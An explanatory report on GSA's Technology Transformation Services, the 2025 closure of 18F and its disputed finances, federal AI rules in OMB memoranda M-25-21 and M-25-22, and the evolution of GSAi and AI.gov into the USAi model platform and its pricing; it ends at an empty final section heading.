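# GSA's Technology Transformation Services, 18F and the US Federal Government's AI Tools

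## What Technology Transformation Services is and where it stands in federal AI policy

Technology Transformation Services (TTS) is the technology unit of the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that provides buildings, purchasing and shared services to other federal agencies. TTS builds and runs software that many agencies share, such as the account people use to sign in to government websites. Since early 2025, GSA has closed 18F, the digital consultancy inside TTS, and opened USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI models from several companies. GSA has also gained considerable influence over the terms on which the government buys AI, though its purchasing staff, rather than TTS, handle much of that work.

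TTS does not write federal AI policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues the binding rules on how agencies use and buy AI, and each agency makes its own decisions within them.

### How TTS became part of GSA's purchasing arm

GSA dates from 1949 and has two main branches. The Public Buildings Service manages the government's offices, and the Federal Acquisition Service (FAS) negotiates and manages government-wide purchasing. FAS does more than $125 billion in business with about 16,000 companies, according to *GSA appoints former banking exec as new government contracting head* (Will, 2026).

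According to Public Spend Forum (2017), GSA started TTS in 2016 to bring 18F and several other technology programmes together. TTS was separate from FAS at first, but in June 2017 GSA's acting administrator, Tim Horne, announced that it would move under FAS and changed its name from Technology Transformation Service to Technology Transformation Services. Nextgov's *GSA Reorganizes to Support White House Innovation Office* (2017) describes the stated aim as working better with the White House. Horne told staff that the Trump administration wanted greater success than the two bodies had achieved separately, and that this called for a larger organisation.

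TTS is still part of FAS. The director of TTS is also a deputy commissioner of FAS, and the director at the time used both titles in GSA's *TTS made a lasting impact with civic tech in FY24*. GSA's *Performance Work Statement* (2026), a contracting document from May of that year, places TTS within FAS. It outlines a set of blanket purchase agreements, standing arrangements under which TTS programmes could order technology work from outside companies.

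### Services and funding

Login.gov gives members of the public one account for many government websites and verifies their identity when a service requires it. GSA dates the service to 2017. In August 2026, OMB ordered agencies to adopt it on their public-facing websites, though they may also use commercial identity providers (Robles, 2026, *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*). A month earlier, GSA had asked a White House design team to help make Login.gov easier to use, while keeping the decision on which changes to adopt (Konkel, 2026, *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov*).

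Cloud.gov is a hosting platform where agencies run their websites and applications. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme places experienced technologists in agencies for fixed terms. The 10x fund collects ideas from federal employees and takes the promising ones through up to four phases of investigation and testing. Login.gov began as one of these ideas.

Most of these services still belonged to TTS in September 2026. *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency* (Will, 2026) listed Login.gov, cloud.gov, the Fellows and FedRAMP among TTS's programmes. It also listed the Centers of Excellence, which advise agencies on modernising their technology, and the public information sites USAGov and Digital.gov. The list was not exhaustive, so it is unclear whether the 10x fund and the US Digital Corps, which were not on it, still belonged to TTS. GSA's *TTS offices*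 described the Corps, a fellowship for junior technologists, as part of the unit in 2024.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, matters most for AI because agencies mostly reach commercial AI models as cloud services. Before an agency runs a computer system, one of its officials must sign an authority to operate, a formal decision that the system is secure enough and that the agency accepts the remaining risk. If every agency did its own review from scratch, a company selling one cloud service to twenty agencies could face twenty full security reviews. FedRAMP reviews the service against a common standard and agencies reuse the results, though each agency must still sign its own authority to operate.

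FedRAMP authorization has been slow and expensive, and companies used to need an agency sponsor before they could enter the queue. In 2025 the programme launched FedRAMP 20x, which automates more of the review and drops the sponsorship requirement. It also gave priority to conversational AI products that federal workers would use routinely. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) gives January 2026 as the date of the first three authorizations under that priority, all at the "Low" level, which is for systems where a breach would do limited harm.

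TTS is funded mainly by fees from other agencies and by congressional appropriations. Login.gov, cloud.gov, the Fellows and the Centers of Excellence have long had to recover their costs by charging the agencies that use them, as 18F did. They operate through the Acquisition Services Fund, a revolving fund replenished by those fees. USAGov, Digital.gov and FedRAMP have relied instead on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, to which Congress appropriates money. TTS has also received one-off sums, including pandemic relief money that it was still drawing on under Ann Lewis, an earlier director, as Federal News Network reported in *American Rescue Plan Act funding continues to pay dividends for GSA's TTS*.

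In an evaluation that began in 2022, GSA's inspector general found that GSA had told other agencies Login.gov met a federal identity-checking standard when it did not. The standard required a physical or biometric comparison, which Login.gov had never included. GSA had billed those agencies more than $10 million. The inspector general held FAS partly responsible because it had failed to supervise the programme.

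### Directors since January 2025

Thomas Shedd, who came from Tesla, became TTS director and deputy FAS commissioner in January 2025. On February 19, 2026, GSA moved him to a new post as senior adviser for fraud prevention. GSA's announcement, *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*, credits Shedd with expanding Login.gov and "drastically reducing operating costs" but gives no figure for the savings.

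Greg Barbaccia became acting director the same day and remained Federal Chief Information Officer at OMB. For about six months, he worked in the office that writes the AI rules while also running the GSA unit that helps agencies carry them out. His name on a decision from that period therefore does not show which office made it.

Sam Corcos followed in August 2026, again as acting director. He entered government through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk, and had been the Treasury Department's chief information officer since May 2025. Will (2026) reported in *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio* that Corcos kept the Treasury job and also became acting deputy commissioner of FAS and acting head of Login.gov. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles*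 that GSA moved to reinstate the director of FedRAMP in the same round of changes.

Corcos was still acting director on September 23, when several TTS employees received an email requiring them to submit a résumé within two days for "potential reassignment" elsewhere in GSA. They could instead choose deferred resignation or, if eligible, early retirement, and had until October 19 to decide. Will obtained the email, which does not give the number of people affected.

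On November 4, 2026, GSA named Jennifer Hill commissioner of FAS, the post above Corcos. Hill, a former banking executive, had advised GSA since February. She replaced Laura Stanton, who had been acting commissioner since April. Hill plans to hire 1,000 people, with an emphasis on entry-level staff, according to *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis* (Robles, 2026). The purchasing side of FAS is therefore preparing to grow weeks after some of FAS's technologists had to choose between reassignment and leaving.

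### Who decides what on federal AI

On April 3, 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued two memoranda: M-25-21 on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 on how they buy it. They replaced two Biden administration memoranda but kept much of their content, hence the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House promised that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT and add no new layers of approval. Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system.

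*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The largest agencies also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board, chaired at deputy-secretary level, and 180 days to publish an AI strategy. All agencies must send OMB a public compliance plan, or a statement that they do not use AI and do not expect to. They also had 270 days to write a policy on generative AI. Agencies outside defence and intelligence must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

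The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, or on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. Human review of the output does not take a system out of the category. Some uses fall into it by presumption, among them deciding who qualifies for benefits, identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, and hiring or dismissing federal employees. For such uses an agency must:

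- test the system before deployment and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development work reviews;
- monitor the system once it is running, and train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight, and a timely human review and chance of appeal for people harmed by a decision, where appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, again where appropriate.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. The Biden-era guidance had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. Anex-Reis, an analyst quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, expected the single high-impact category to be easier for agencies because they now make only one determination.

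However, much depends on the agencies' judgment. An agency official may determine in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The chief AI officer may waive a required practice after finding that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish summaries of waivers and determinations, but nobody outside the agency has to approve either beforehand.

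The memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and for older contracts that agencies extend after that date. Agencies should favour American AI. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent, and must protect the agency against lock-in, where changing supplier becomes too expensive. They must also let the agency regularly test the product on data that the vendor cannot see. In a footnote, Vought suggests that agencies could give credit for certain pricing practices, including prices without bulk arrangements, minimum spending or exclusive discounts. The memorandum does not cover common commercial software with some AI inside it, such as a word processor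 that corrects grammar.

GSA's role is to help other agencies. M-25-22 required GSA to plan a public guide to buying AI within 100 days and to build an online repository within 200 days, open only to the executive branch, where agencies could share contract language and negotiated prices. Neither memorandum gives GSA the power to approve or refuse another agency's use of AI.

The AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, added to GSA's tasks. Unlike the OMB memoranda, it consists of recommended actions. Two of those on government adoption name GSA as the responsible agency:

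- GSA is to manage an "AI procurement toolbox", in coordination with OMB, from which any agency can choose among several models while complying with privacy, data and transparency law. Agencies should be able to adapt the models to their needs and see a catalogue of how others use AI.
- GSA is to lead a programme for transferring advanced AI capabilities and uses quickly from one agency to another.

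MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported on the toolbox along with a stronger role for the council of chief AI officers and an exchange of AI specialists between agencies. GSA has since cited the plan as grounds for different kinds of action. The Hill reported that GSA cited it when adding AI products to its purchasing catalogue, which FAS handles. GSA also presented USAi as support for the plan, and that work is credited to TTS engineers and GSA IT, the agency's internal technology office.

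Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a language model to help decide claims. It can find a product through a GSA contract, and FedRAMP may already have reviewed the cloud service. The agency must still write the protections of M-25-22 into its order and sign its own authority to operate. It must also treat the use as high-impact or explain in writing why it is not. An official must accept the risk of using AI for that purpose, which is a separate decision from the security approval. TTS may have helped at several points, but it does not decide whether the agency should use the model for claims.

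### AI work at TTS before 2025

Earlier AI work at TTS was mostly advice and teaching. The Centers of Excellence published an *AI Guide for Government* and ran the AI Community of Practice, a network where federal employees compared methods and problems. GSA also worked with OMB on annual AI training for federal staff under the AI Training Act of 2022. Some of the work was more experimental. About a fifth of the ideas 10x received in 2024 were about AI, and one 10x project built an AI "sandbox", a closed environment where staff could try out models.

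The advisory work continued after the change of administration, at least at first. In M-25-21, Vought still directed agencies to the community of practice for help with sharing code and to the annual training to build their staff's skills. But in early 2025, DOGE allies at GSA rebranded the sandbox as GSAi, a chatbot for the agency's employees.

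## The closure of 18F in March 2025

Other agencies paid 18F by the hour for its designers, engineers and purchasing specialists. It worked on more than 450 projects in just under eleven years. GSA abolished it overnight on March 1, 2025, and by the end of that year TTS as a whole had lost about two-thirds of its staff. GSA's leaders called 18F non-critical and too expensive. Former 18F staff argue that it saved agencies money and that GSA closed it for political reasons.

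### What 18F did and how agencies hired it

GSA's administrator, Dan Tangherlini, announced 18F on March 19, 2014, naming it after GSA's headquarters at 1800 F Street in Washington. Staff from the White House, OMB and GSA had begun discussing such a team in January 2013, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) links its founding to the failure of HealthCare.gov, the health insurance website that broke down at its launch in October 2013. That failure gave the staff a stronger case for the team, and they could recruit from the many Presidential Innovation Fellows who wanted to stay in government when their terms ended.

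An agency that wanted 18F's help signed an agreement with GSA. Most outside clients first had to determine that a private company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply. GSA paid 18F's salaries from the Acquisition Services Fund, and 18F had to repay the fund from its fees. In fiscal year 2016 it charged up to $205 an hour, and by February 2025 the rate was $250.

No agency had to hire 18F. Eaves and Hartley contrast it with the US Digital Service, a White House team founded the same year that sometimes went into troubled projects uninvited. The US Digital Service became DOGE in January 2025. 18F's staff worked in small teams beside the client's employees. They released a working version of the software early, tested it with users and revised it, and published the code so that other agencies could reuse it.

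Much of 18F's work was helping agencies buy software rather than writing it for them. It helped the Social Security Administration plan how to buy a system for processing disability cases, and it drafted a request for proposals for a child welfare data system at the Department of Health and Human Services. Its technologists could also help a contracting officer judge whether a vendor was delivering what it had promised.

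When clients kept having the same problem, 18F sometimes built a shared product. Eaves and Hartley put the cost of setting up even a one-page government website at $3 million or more, because of the rules on security, privacy and accessibility. 18F therefore built Federalist, a publishing platform that met those rules from the start and that Cloud.gov later absorbed. Cloud.gov and Login.gov were also part of 18F before they became separate TTS programmes.

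Direct File, a free website for filing federal income tax returns, was 18F's best-known project. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) owned and ran it, and staff from 18F and the US Digital Service helped build it. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* describes 18F as the IRS's partner in building the platform, while Eaves and Hartley write that 18F helped the IRS create it. Neither account separates 18F's share of the design or code from that of the other teams. Direct File was available to taxpayers in 12 states in 2024 and 25 states in 2025.

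18F charged clients for such work by the hour, which matters for the later argument about its value. Four staff working full time on a project for a month would log about 640 hours, and at the 2025 rate the client would owe GSA $160,000. 18F's accounts would include that fee but not what the finished service saved the client or the public.

### From "deleted" to closed

The most detailed chronology is in the appeal that former 18F staff filed in May 2025, which gives only their side. On January 31, a week after Shedd's appointment, the Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published an article that attacked 18F as left-wing and included the names and pictures of many of its LGBTQ+ employees. Early the next morning Musk reposted it with the word "Deleted". On February 3 he replied to another post, "That group has been deleted." GSA had not yet abolished 18F, which went on working for its clients,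 and its staff received no layoff notices for almost four weeks.

In a letter written after the closure and reproduced in Willison's *18f.org*, the staff said that Shedd, the TTS director, had called them "the gold standard" of civic technology. A former employee separately told FedScoop that Shedd had complimented the programme, but did not repeat that phrase.

Relations between Shedd and the staff had worsened during February. According to the appeal, employees objected when he sent them to interviews with people who would not give their full names, and when he sought administrator access to TTS systems. Late in the month, managers moved sixteen people from 18F to other jobs in GSA.

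Shedd announced the closure in an email sent at 1:01 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025). He wrote that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical" in its reduction in force, the legal procedure for abolishing federal jobs. He also wrote that the decision came "with explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in both the administration and GSA, as Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* reported. He did not name those leaders. GSA put the staff on leave immediately, and their jobs were to end after 60 days. Some could not log in to their computers, and the 18F website went offline.

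GSA did not say how many people it was laying off. Bloomberg Law reported about 85 notices, and a GSA employee gave Federal News Network the same figure. Two of the people affected told Nextgov/FCW the number was about 90, and FedScoop's *Elimination of 18F could slow Trump admin's digital services* reported more than 90. The sixteen reassignments may explain part of the difference, since they would have reduced an office of about 100 people in mid-February to about 85 by the time the notices went out.

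### How far TTS shrank

On March 6, Shedd told TTS employees that the unit would soon be "at least 50% smaller". It would keep only work that law or government policy required, that met the administration's definition of critical, and that GSA's leaders had prioritised. FedScoop's *GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work* lists Login.gov, FedRAMP, cloud.gov and the Presidential Innovation Fellows among the programmes he planned to keep, though he warned that their teams might shrink too.

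In April, GSA told about 130 more TTS employees that it intended to lay them off. Many worked on the Integrated Award Environment, the systems that companies use to do business with the government. One source told FedScoop, in *GSA tech arm faces more workforce cuts*, that further losses there could "break all of federal contracting". The spending law that ended the autumn 2025 government shutdown barred new reductions in force, and in December a federal judge ordered GSA and three other agencies to comply. Shedd then withdrew the April notices, so the layoffs never took place. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order* (2025) quotes an employee who thought the notices had only succeeded in "traumatizing and distracting a hundred people for eight months".

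TTS still shrank by more than Shedd had planned. GSA's inspector general found that TTS's staff had fallen by 67% since January 25, 2025. The closure of 18F, the dismissal of probationary employees and two rounds of deferred resignation offers all contributed. Shedd told the inspector general that TTS had "made the most aggressive changes" to meet the administration's staffing mandates, partly because of its small size and political leadership. The inspector general also concluded that GSA had cut staff across the agency before it had effective plans for reorganising.

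### The dispute over 18F's value

Shedd's email cited two executive orders and a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting". The February 10 order closed the Federal Executive Institute, a leadership school for civil servants, and has no obvious bearing on a software team. In the February 11 order, President Trump directed agencies to begin large-scale layoffs. The consulting memo comes closest to a reason for choosing 18F. GSA was then pressing agencies to cancel contracts that produced only "a report, research, coaching or an artifact". 18F's workshops and written guides fit that description, but, as Federal News Network also pointed out, its software does not.

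Shedd made the financial case at the March 6 meeting, and 18F did have a record of losses. The inspector general's 2016 evaluation covers its first years:

| Fiscal year | Revenue 18F forecast | Revenue it earned | Spending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.8 million | none | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |
| 2015 | $32.6 million | $22.3 million | $31.8 million | $9.5 million |
| 2016 (first nine months) | $84.2 million (full year) | $27.8 million | $41.3 million | $13.5 million |

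The losses totalled $31.66 million. 18F's managers had overestimated revenue each year while the staff grew from 33 in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016. Employees spent 48% of their time on billable work, a little below the 50% to 53% in 18F's financial model. The rest included leave and training, as well as $2.3 million worth of time on blog posts, social media and other promotion. GSA's administrator at the time, Denise Turner Roth, replied that GSA often invested in programmes that lost money at first, and that many others in the same fund were not expected to break even either.

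The inspector general also found that half of 18F's 202 project agreements had start dates before they were signed. Staff had already logged billable hours on 50 of those projects, which put payment at risk if the client refused to sign.

18F's record on security was worse. In *GSA OIG Issues New Report on 18F's Noncompliance* (2017), the inspector general reported that GSA had not approved 86% of the software 18F was using. None of its 18 information systems had a proper authority to operate for the whole review period, and at least two contained personal information. The inspector general blamed managers both in GSA's own IT office and at 18F. A separate GSA inquiry that year found gross mismanagement by TTS's leadership, but concluded that paying for the unit from the Acquisition Services Fund was not improper.

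Most of this evidence was about eight years old when GSA closed 18F, and GSA had agreed to fix the problems when they were identified. Federal News Network reported that the office had since regained some of its clients' trust. It also faulted 18F for the false claims about Login.gov's identity checks, although Login.gov had become a separate programme.

Shedd told staff that 18F fell about $18 million short in fiscal year 2024 and lost $5 million in fiscal year 2025, which was five months old when the office closed. The 2025 loss is equivalent to $12 million over a full year, so on his figures the losses may have been narrowing. The 2024 shortfall is surprisingly large. It comes to $200,000 per person for a staff of about 90, which would mean that fees covered only a modest part of what 18F cost, unless the office was considerably bigger that year. Shedd also said that 18F's prices were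 at the "very high end" of the consulting market and would have had to rise further.

The staff's figures are harder to test. In the appeal they write that 18F's work "mostly paid for itself", conceding some shortfall, and that it still had tens of millions of dollars' worth of client work to do. The main savings figure comes from Eaves and Hartley, who credit CALC, an 18F tool for comparing contract prices across agencies, with saving "hundreds of millions" by steering government buyers towards cheaper vendors. Hartley co-founded 18F, and the article does not explain how she and Eaves reached the number. Checking it would require an estimate of what agencies would have paid without the tool.

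The early losses are well established because the inspector general worked from GSA's records. An auditor could check Shedd's later figures against the accounts of the Acquisition Services Fund, and MeriTalk reported that the inspector general planned to examine the closure during fiscal year 2026. But even an exact figure for the losses would not show whether 18F was worth keeping, because GSA bore the losses while any savings went to the agencies that hired 18F. The office could have cost GSA $18 million a year and still saved the government more than that. Neither Shedd nor Eaves and Hartley offer a calculation showing whether it did.

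### The unfinished projects

Three former employees told FedScoop what work had stopped. 18F had been helping the State Department to modernise passport renewal, a project that one of them said had moved slowly before the team arrived. It was also improving a platform that helps Americans abroad, including members of the military, to vote, and rebuilding the National Weather Service's website and the interface that other software uses to retrieve the agency's data. Clients could not easily continue alone because, as one former employee pointed out, an agency with the skills to build such a tool would not have come to 18F.

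GSA did not name a successor team in its statement to FedScoop, and it remains unclear whether other federal technologists took over the passport, voting and weather projects. Some expertise stayed in GSA with the sixteen people managers had reassigned. Direct File's future depended on the IRS and Republican opposition as well as on 18F, and the IRS did not offer the service in the 2026 filing season.

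### The staff's appeal

On May 28, 2025, five former employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal workers' challenges to their dismissal. They asked to represent about 80 colleagues as well, and wanted the board to reinstate everyone with back pay. Newsday noted that President Trump had recently fired the board's chairwoman.

The appellants argue, in part, that GSA should have let them compete for comparable jobs elsewhere in TTS or GSA. In a reduction in force, an agency normally ranks the employees in a defined "competitive area" by factors such as length of service, and those with higher standing may be able to take the jobs of those below them. GSA drew the area around 18F alone and then abolished every job in it, so there were no jobs left to take. When staff asked for the rankings, GSA replied that it had used "liquidation provisions",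 under which standing does not count.

They also argue that the layoff was a pretext. A lawful reduction in force abolishes positions, but they believe Musk and DOGE wanted to remove particular people because of their perceived politics, their support for diversity programmes and their objections to DOGE's demands for access. They cite Musk's posts and the fact that FAS advertised jobs much like their own within about thirty days of the notices. The posts show that Musk wanted 18F gone, but not that he gave the order. The job advertisements are more direct evidence of whether GSA still needed the work.

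The appeal was still pending on the first anniversary of the closure, according to a statement by former 18F staff (2026). At about the same time, two employment lawyers wrote in Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* that they knew of no board ruling on any of the Trump administration's reductions in force. The board had also refused to hear such cases as class actions. If it takes the same approach here, the former staff will have to pursue separate appeals or ask the board to combine them. No ruling on the 18F case was publicly known by early December 2026, but the board does not publish its dockets, so an early decision could have gone unreported.

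## From the leaked AI.gov project to the USAi platform

In February 2025, before GSA closed 18F, Shedd told staff that the administration would use AI throughout the government and that TTS would help build the new tools. In August GSA opened USAi, which grew out of GSAi, the chatbot for its own employees. USAi probably also continues AI.gov, a TTS project whose code leaked in June, but GSA does not appear to have confirmed that.

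### Shedd's plans and the objections to them

A recording of the February meeting leaked, and 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* quotes it at length. Shedd wanted "AI coding agents" that would write software for many agencies and learn partly from existing government contracts. He also wanted to gather contracts in one place and analyse them, at GSA and more widely. He proposed connecting Login.gov to personal records at agencies such as the Social Security Administration to identify people more reliably and detect fraud.

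An employee objected that the Privacy Act forbids agencies from sharing personal information without consent, and staff called the Login.gov plan "an illegal task". Shedd answered that the government should try to get consent but "should still push forward and see what we can do". The act has exceptions, so the plan's legality would have depended on how TTS designed the connection.

The proposals for coding agents and contract analysis were also unpopular. Employees called the internal reaction "pretty unanimously negative", according to 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump’s Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government*. They worried that AI would introduce bugs and security flaws into government software, or recommend cancelling contracts that agencies needed. The worry about contracts was plausible because GSA was pressing agencies to cancel consulting contracts at the time.

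### GSA's internal chatbot

GSA had been developing GSAi for months before DOGE sped up the release. *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) cites WIRED's reporting that about 150 employees tried it in February and about 1,500 had it by early March. Later that month, GSA opened it to all its staff. Users could choose between two Claude models from Anthropic and a Llama model from Meta. An internal memo suggested using the chatbot to draft emails, summarise text and write code, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*.

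DOGE hoped to eventually use GSAi on contract and procurement data, much as Shedd had proposed. But FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers* cites a GSA official as saying that the models in the released version had no access to the agency's internal knowledge bases and that employees were not to use the tool for official decisions. GSA logged employees' prompts but did not treat the conversations as federal records.

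The same official said GSA would judge the chatbot by how many people used it, not by hours or workers saved. beSpacific's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* quotes a WIRED passage that includes the question of whether giving everyone AI "legitimizes more layoffs". But GSA closed 18F before most employees had the chatbot, and Shedd did not cite the chatbot among his reasons for the cuts at TTS.

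By August 2025 more than half of GSA's staff were using internal AI tools every day, according to its deputy administrator, Stephen Ehikian, in Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government*. His figure may include tools other than the chatbot, and it does not show whether the tools saved time. The next month, in *AI strategies and compliance plan*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman (2025), listed current and planned uses, such as summarizing meetings, writing first drafts of code and procurement documents, and correcting errors in large datasets. These uses were more modest than Shedd's proposal for agents that would write software for the whole government.

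### The AI.gov code

In June 2025, 404 Media found an early version of an AI.gov website through TTS's public account on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. TTS was building a chatbot and an application programming interface (API), which would let agencies' own software send requests to AI models. An analytics feature would show how much a particular government team was using AI. The website listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers, and the code showed that TTS was also working to connect to Meta's models and to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. The planned launch date was July 4.

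At the time of the leak, AI.gov redirected to the White House's website, and it is unclear whether TTS ever launched anything at that address. GSA registered a different address, usai.gov, in July and opened USAi there on August 14, six weeks after the date in the leaked code.

TTS worked on both projects, and USAi has the same three parts as AI.gov. Their slogans are also nearly identical. The leaked page had "Three powerful AI tools. One integrated platform." The USAi home page, GSA's *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government*, has "Three powerful SI tools. Industry-leading models. One integrated platform." GSA now writes "SI" (super intelligence) where it used to write "AI".

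The simplest explanation is that TTS renamed the project and moved it to a new address. But GSA's history of USAi refers only to "early GSA prototypes" and names just one, the staff chatbot. TTS could instead have abandoned AI.gov and reused its design and wording for USAi.

### Who built USAi and how agencies use it

GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* credits TTS, GSA IT and other departments with building the platform, but does not specify what each did. Two fellows worked on the chatbot. One planned its development, and the other made the existing code more stable and accessible. TTS runs the service, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026), but Whitman, whose post covers all of GSA, is the official who speaks about it most often. His statements describe GSA's plans for USAi but do not identify which of them came from TTS.

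During the free trial, an agency joined in stages. GSA staff held introductory calls and demonstrated the product, and the agency signed a memorandum of understanding. The USAi team then set up a dedicated environment for it, working with contacts at the agency. Employees could use the platform, as could contractors with access to the agency's network. USAi gives them three tools:

- Chat is a chatbot in which the user can choose among models from different companies.
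- The API connects models to an agency's own software. GSA based it on OpenAI's format for requests, so developers can switch to another company's model without rebuilding the connection.
- Console is the administrators' dashboard. They use it to manage accounts, compare models and follow usage and costs.

A benefits office, for example, could have staff try several models in Chat on the same made-up letters. If one worked well, the office's developers could use the API to add it to their correspondence software, and managers could track the cost in Console. The agency could also buy the product separately through the usual federal contracts.

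At launch, USAi offered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Early demonstrations had included up to six other suppliers, among them Amazon, the French company Mistral AI and Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft joined within about three months, and xAI had joined by April 2026. GSA removed Anthropic's Claude for part of 2026 and later restored it.

### How GSA tests the models

GSA chooses which models to offer and focuses on American ones. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reports three tests that officials described. Evaluators check whether a model produces harmful output such as hate speech, then measure how well it answers questions. They also red-team the model, deliberately trying to make it fail. The officials did not say what results a model needs to pass.

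Agencies can see the results and, according to Whitman, use Console to give several models the same tests, compare the answers side by side and export the data for an internal review or outside audit. He also wrote that GSA was preparing joint tests with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the government's cybersecurity agency, but it is unclear whether these took place.

Users also rate the answers they receive. According to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies*, GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said the agency uses the ratings to rank suppliers and find out which models suit which subjects, such as purchasing or buildings. The ratings show which answers employees liked, but an agency would still need to check accuracy separately, because an employee who asks about an unfamiliar rule may well give a high rating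 to a wrong answer that sounds confident.

### What USAi records and who can see it

The models run on FedRAMP-authorized cloud services. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, the companies that make the models cannot see prompts, answers or uploaded documents. GSA encrypts the data and keeps each agency's data separate.

USAi records each user's name, email address, prompts and uploaded documents, along with the answers they receive. It also logs their location, what they click and which models they call through the API. Administrators at the user's agency can read these logs for a limited period before USAi deletes them automatically. The policy lets agencies use the information "for their own purposes", including but not limited to audits, investigations and record-keeping.

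Console summarizes such records. GSA's *Drive strategic decisions with AI usage insights* advertises reports on popular topics, trends in use and how teams handle sensitive information. Whitman has said that the data that agencies put into the tools stays private to them, while GSA looks at which agencies use USAi, how many people use it, what they use it for and how it affects their work.

GSA also has an AI Usage Dashboard, which it says is meant to improve processes by showing offices how often and how much its employees and contractors use USAi and Google's Gemini. There is no sign that GSA has disciplined or rewarded anyone based on the figures. But a manager who wants more AI use could treat low use as a failing, even if a chatbot would be little help in the employee's job. The privacy policy leaves each agency to set its own rules on this.

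### How many agencies joined

About three months after the launch, a GSA spokesperson said the agency was "actively partnering" with more than 15 agencies to deploy USAi. According to GSA's budget request of April 3, 2026, 15 agencies were using it and others were on a waiting list. The number of agencies using USAi may still have grown between the two dates, since the earlier figure could include agencies that were still setting it up.

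On June 11, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said that more than 25 agencies were using the platform and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, MeriTalk reported. It is unclear how many had joined by early December.

A count of agencies is also a poor measure of use, because a large department and a small commission each count once. GSA does not appear to have published a total number of users. Whitman said in May that usage varied widely from user to user, according to MeriTalk (2026). He concluded that agencies should pay for what they use rather than buy everyone a flat-rate licence.

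### The end of free access

GSA used the Federal Citizen Services Fund to offer USAi for free. The trial was meant to last six months, but GSA considered extending it after the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025. In the April budget request, GSA announced that it would start charging for USAi in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

GSA's website showed the change slightly earlier. In early September, Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that the site now gave the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", meaning that an agency pays for the platform and also covers the cost of the models it uses. GSA gave no amounts. In October, GSA still promised on *Partnerships*, its page for agencies interested in joining, that it would announce rates soon. On November 25, the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* had the same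 formula, again without figures.

At a webinar on October 27, Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argued for USAi by saying that an agency working alone can spend months getting an authority to operate and then running a long trial, by which time the models have changed. Agencies also run separate pilots that solve "the same problems over and over". With USAi, GSA does "most of the boring work" of buying and testing, according to *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free* (Bracken, 2026).

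The argument is strongest for small agencies, which have few people to do that work. One told GSA it could not have had such tools without USAi. But Palmer gave no measured figure for the savings, and agencies must still make their own security decisions.

Agencies also have cheap alternatives. The same GSA price list includes Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency until February 2027, under a OneGov discount. USAi lets an agency use and compare several companies' models, but an agency content with Gemini may see little reason to pay a platform fee as well.

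TTS has struggled to recover the full cost of its services before, as Nextgov/FCW noted, and 18F's losses were part of Shedd's case for closing it. USAi could run into a similar problem. Model charges rise and fall with use, but GSA has to pay the platform's staff no matter how many agencies join. If half the agencies left, GSA would have to charge the rest roughly twice as much for staffing, cut the team or find money elsewhere.

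### Doubts about the platform and the missing results

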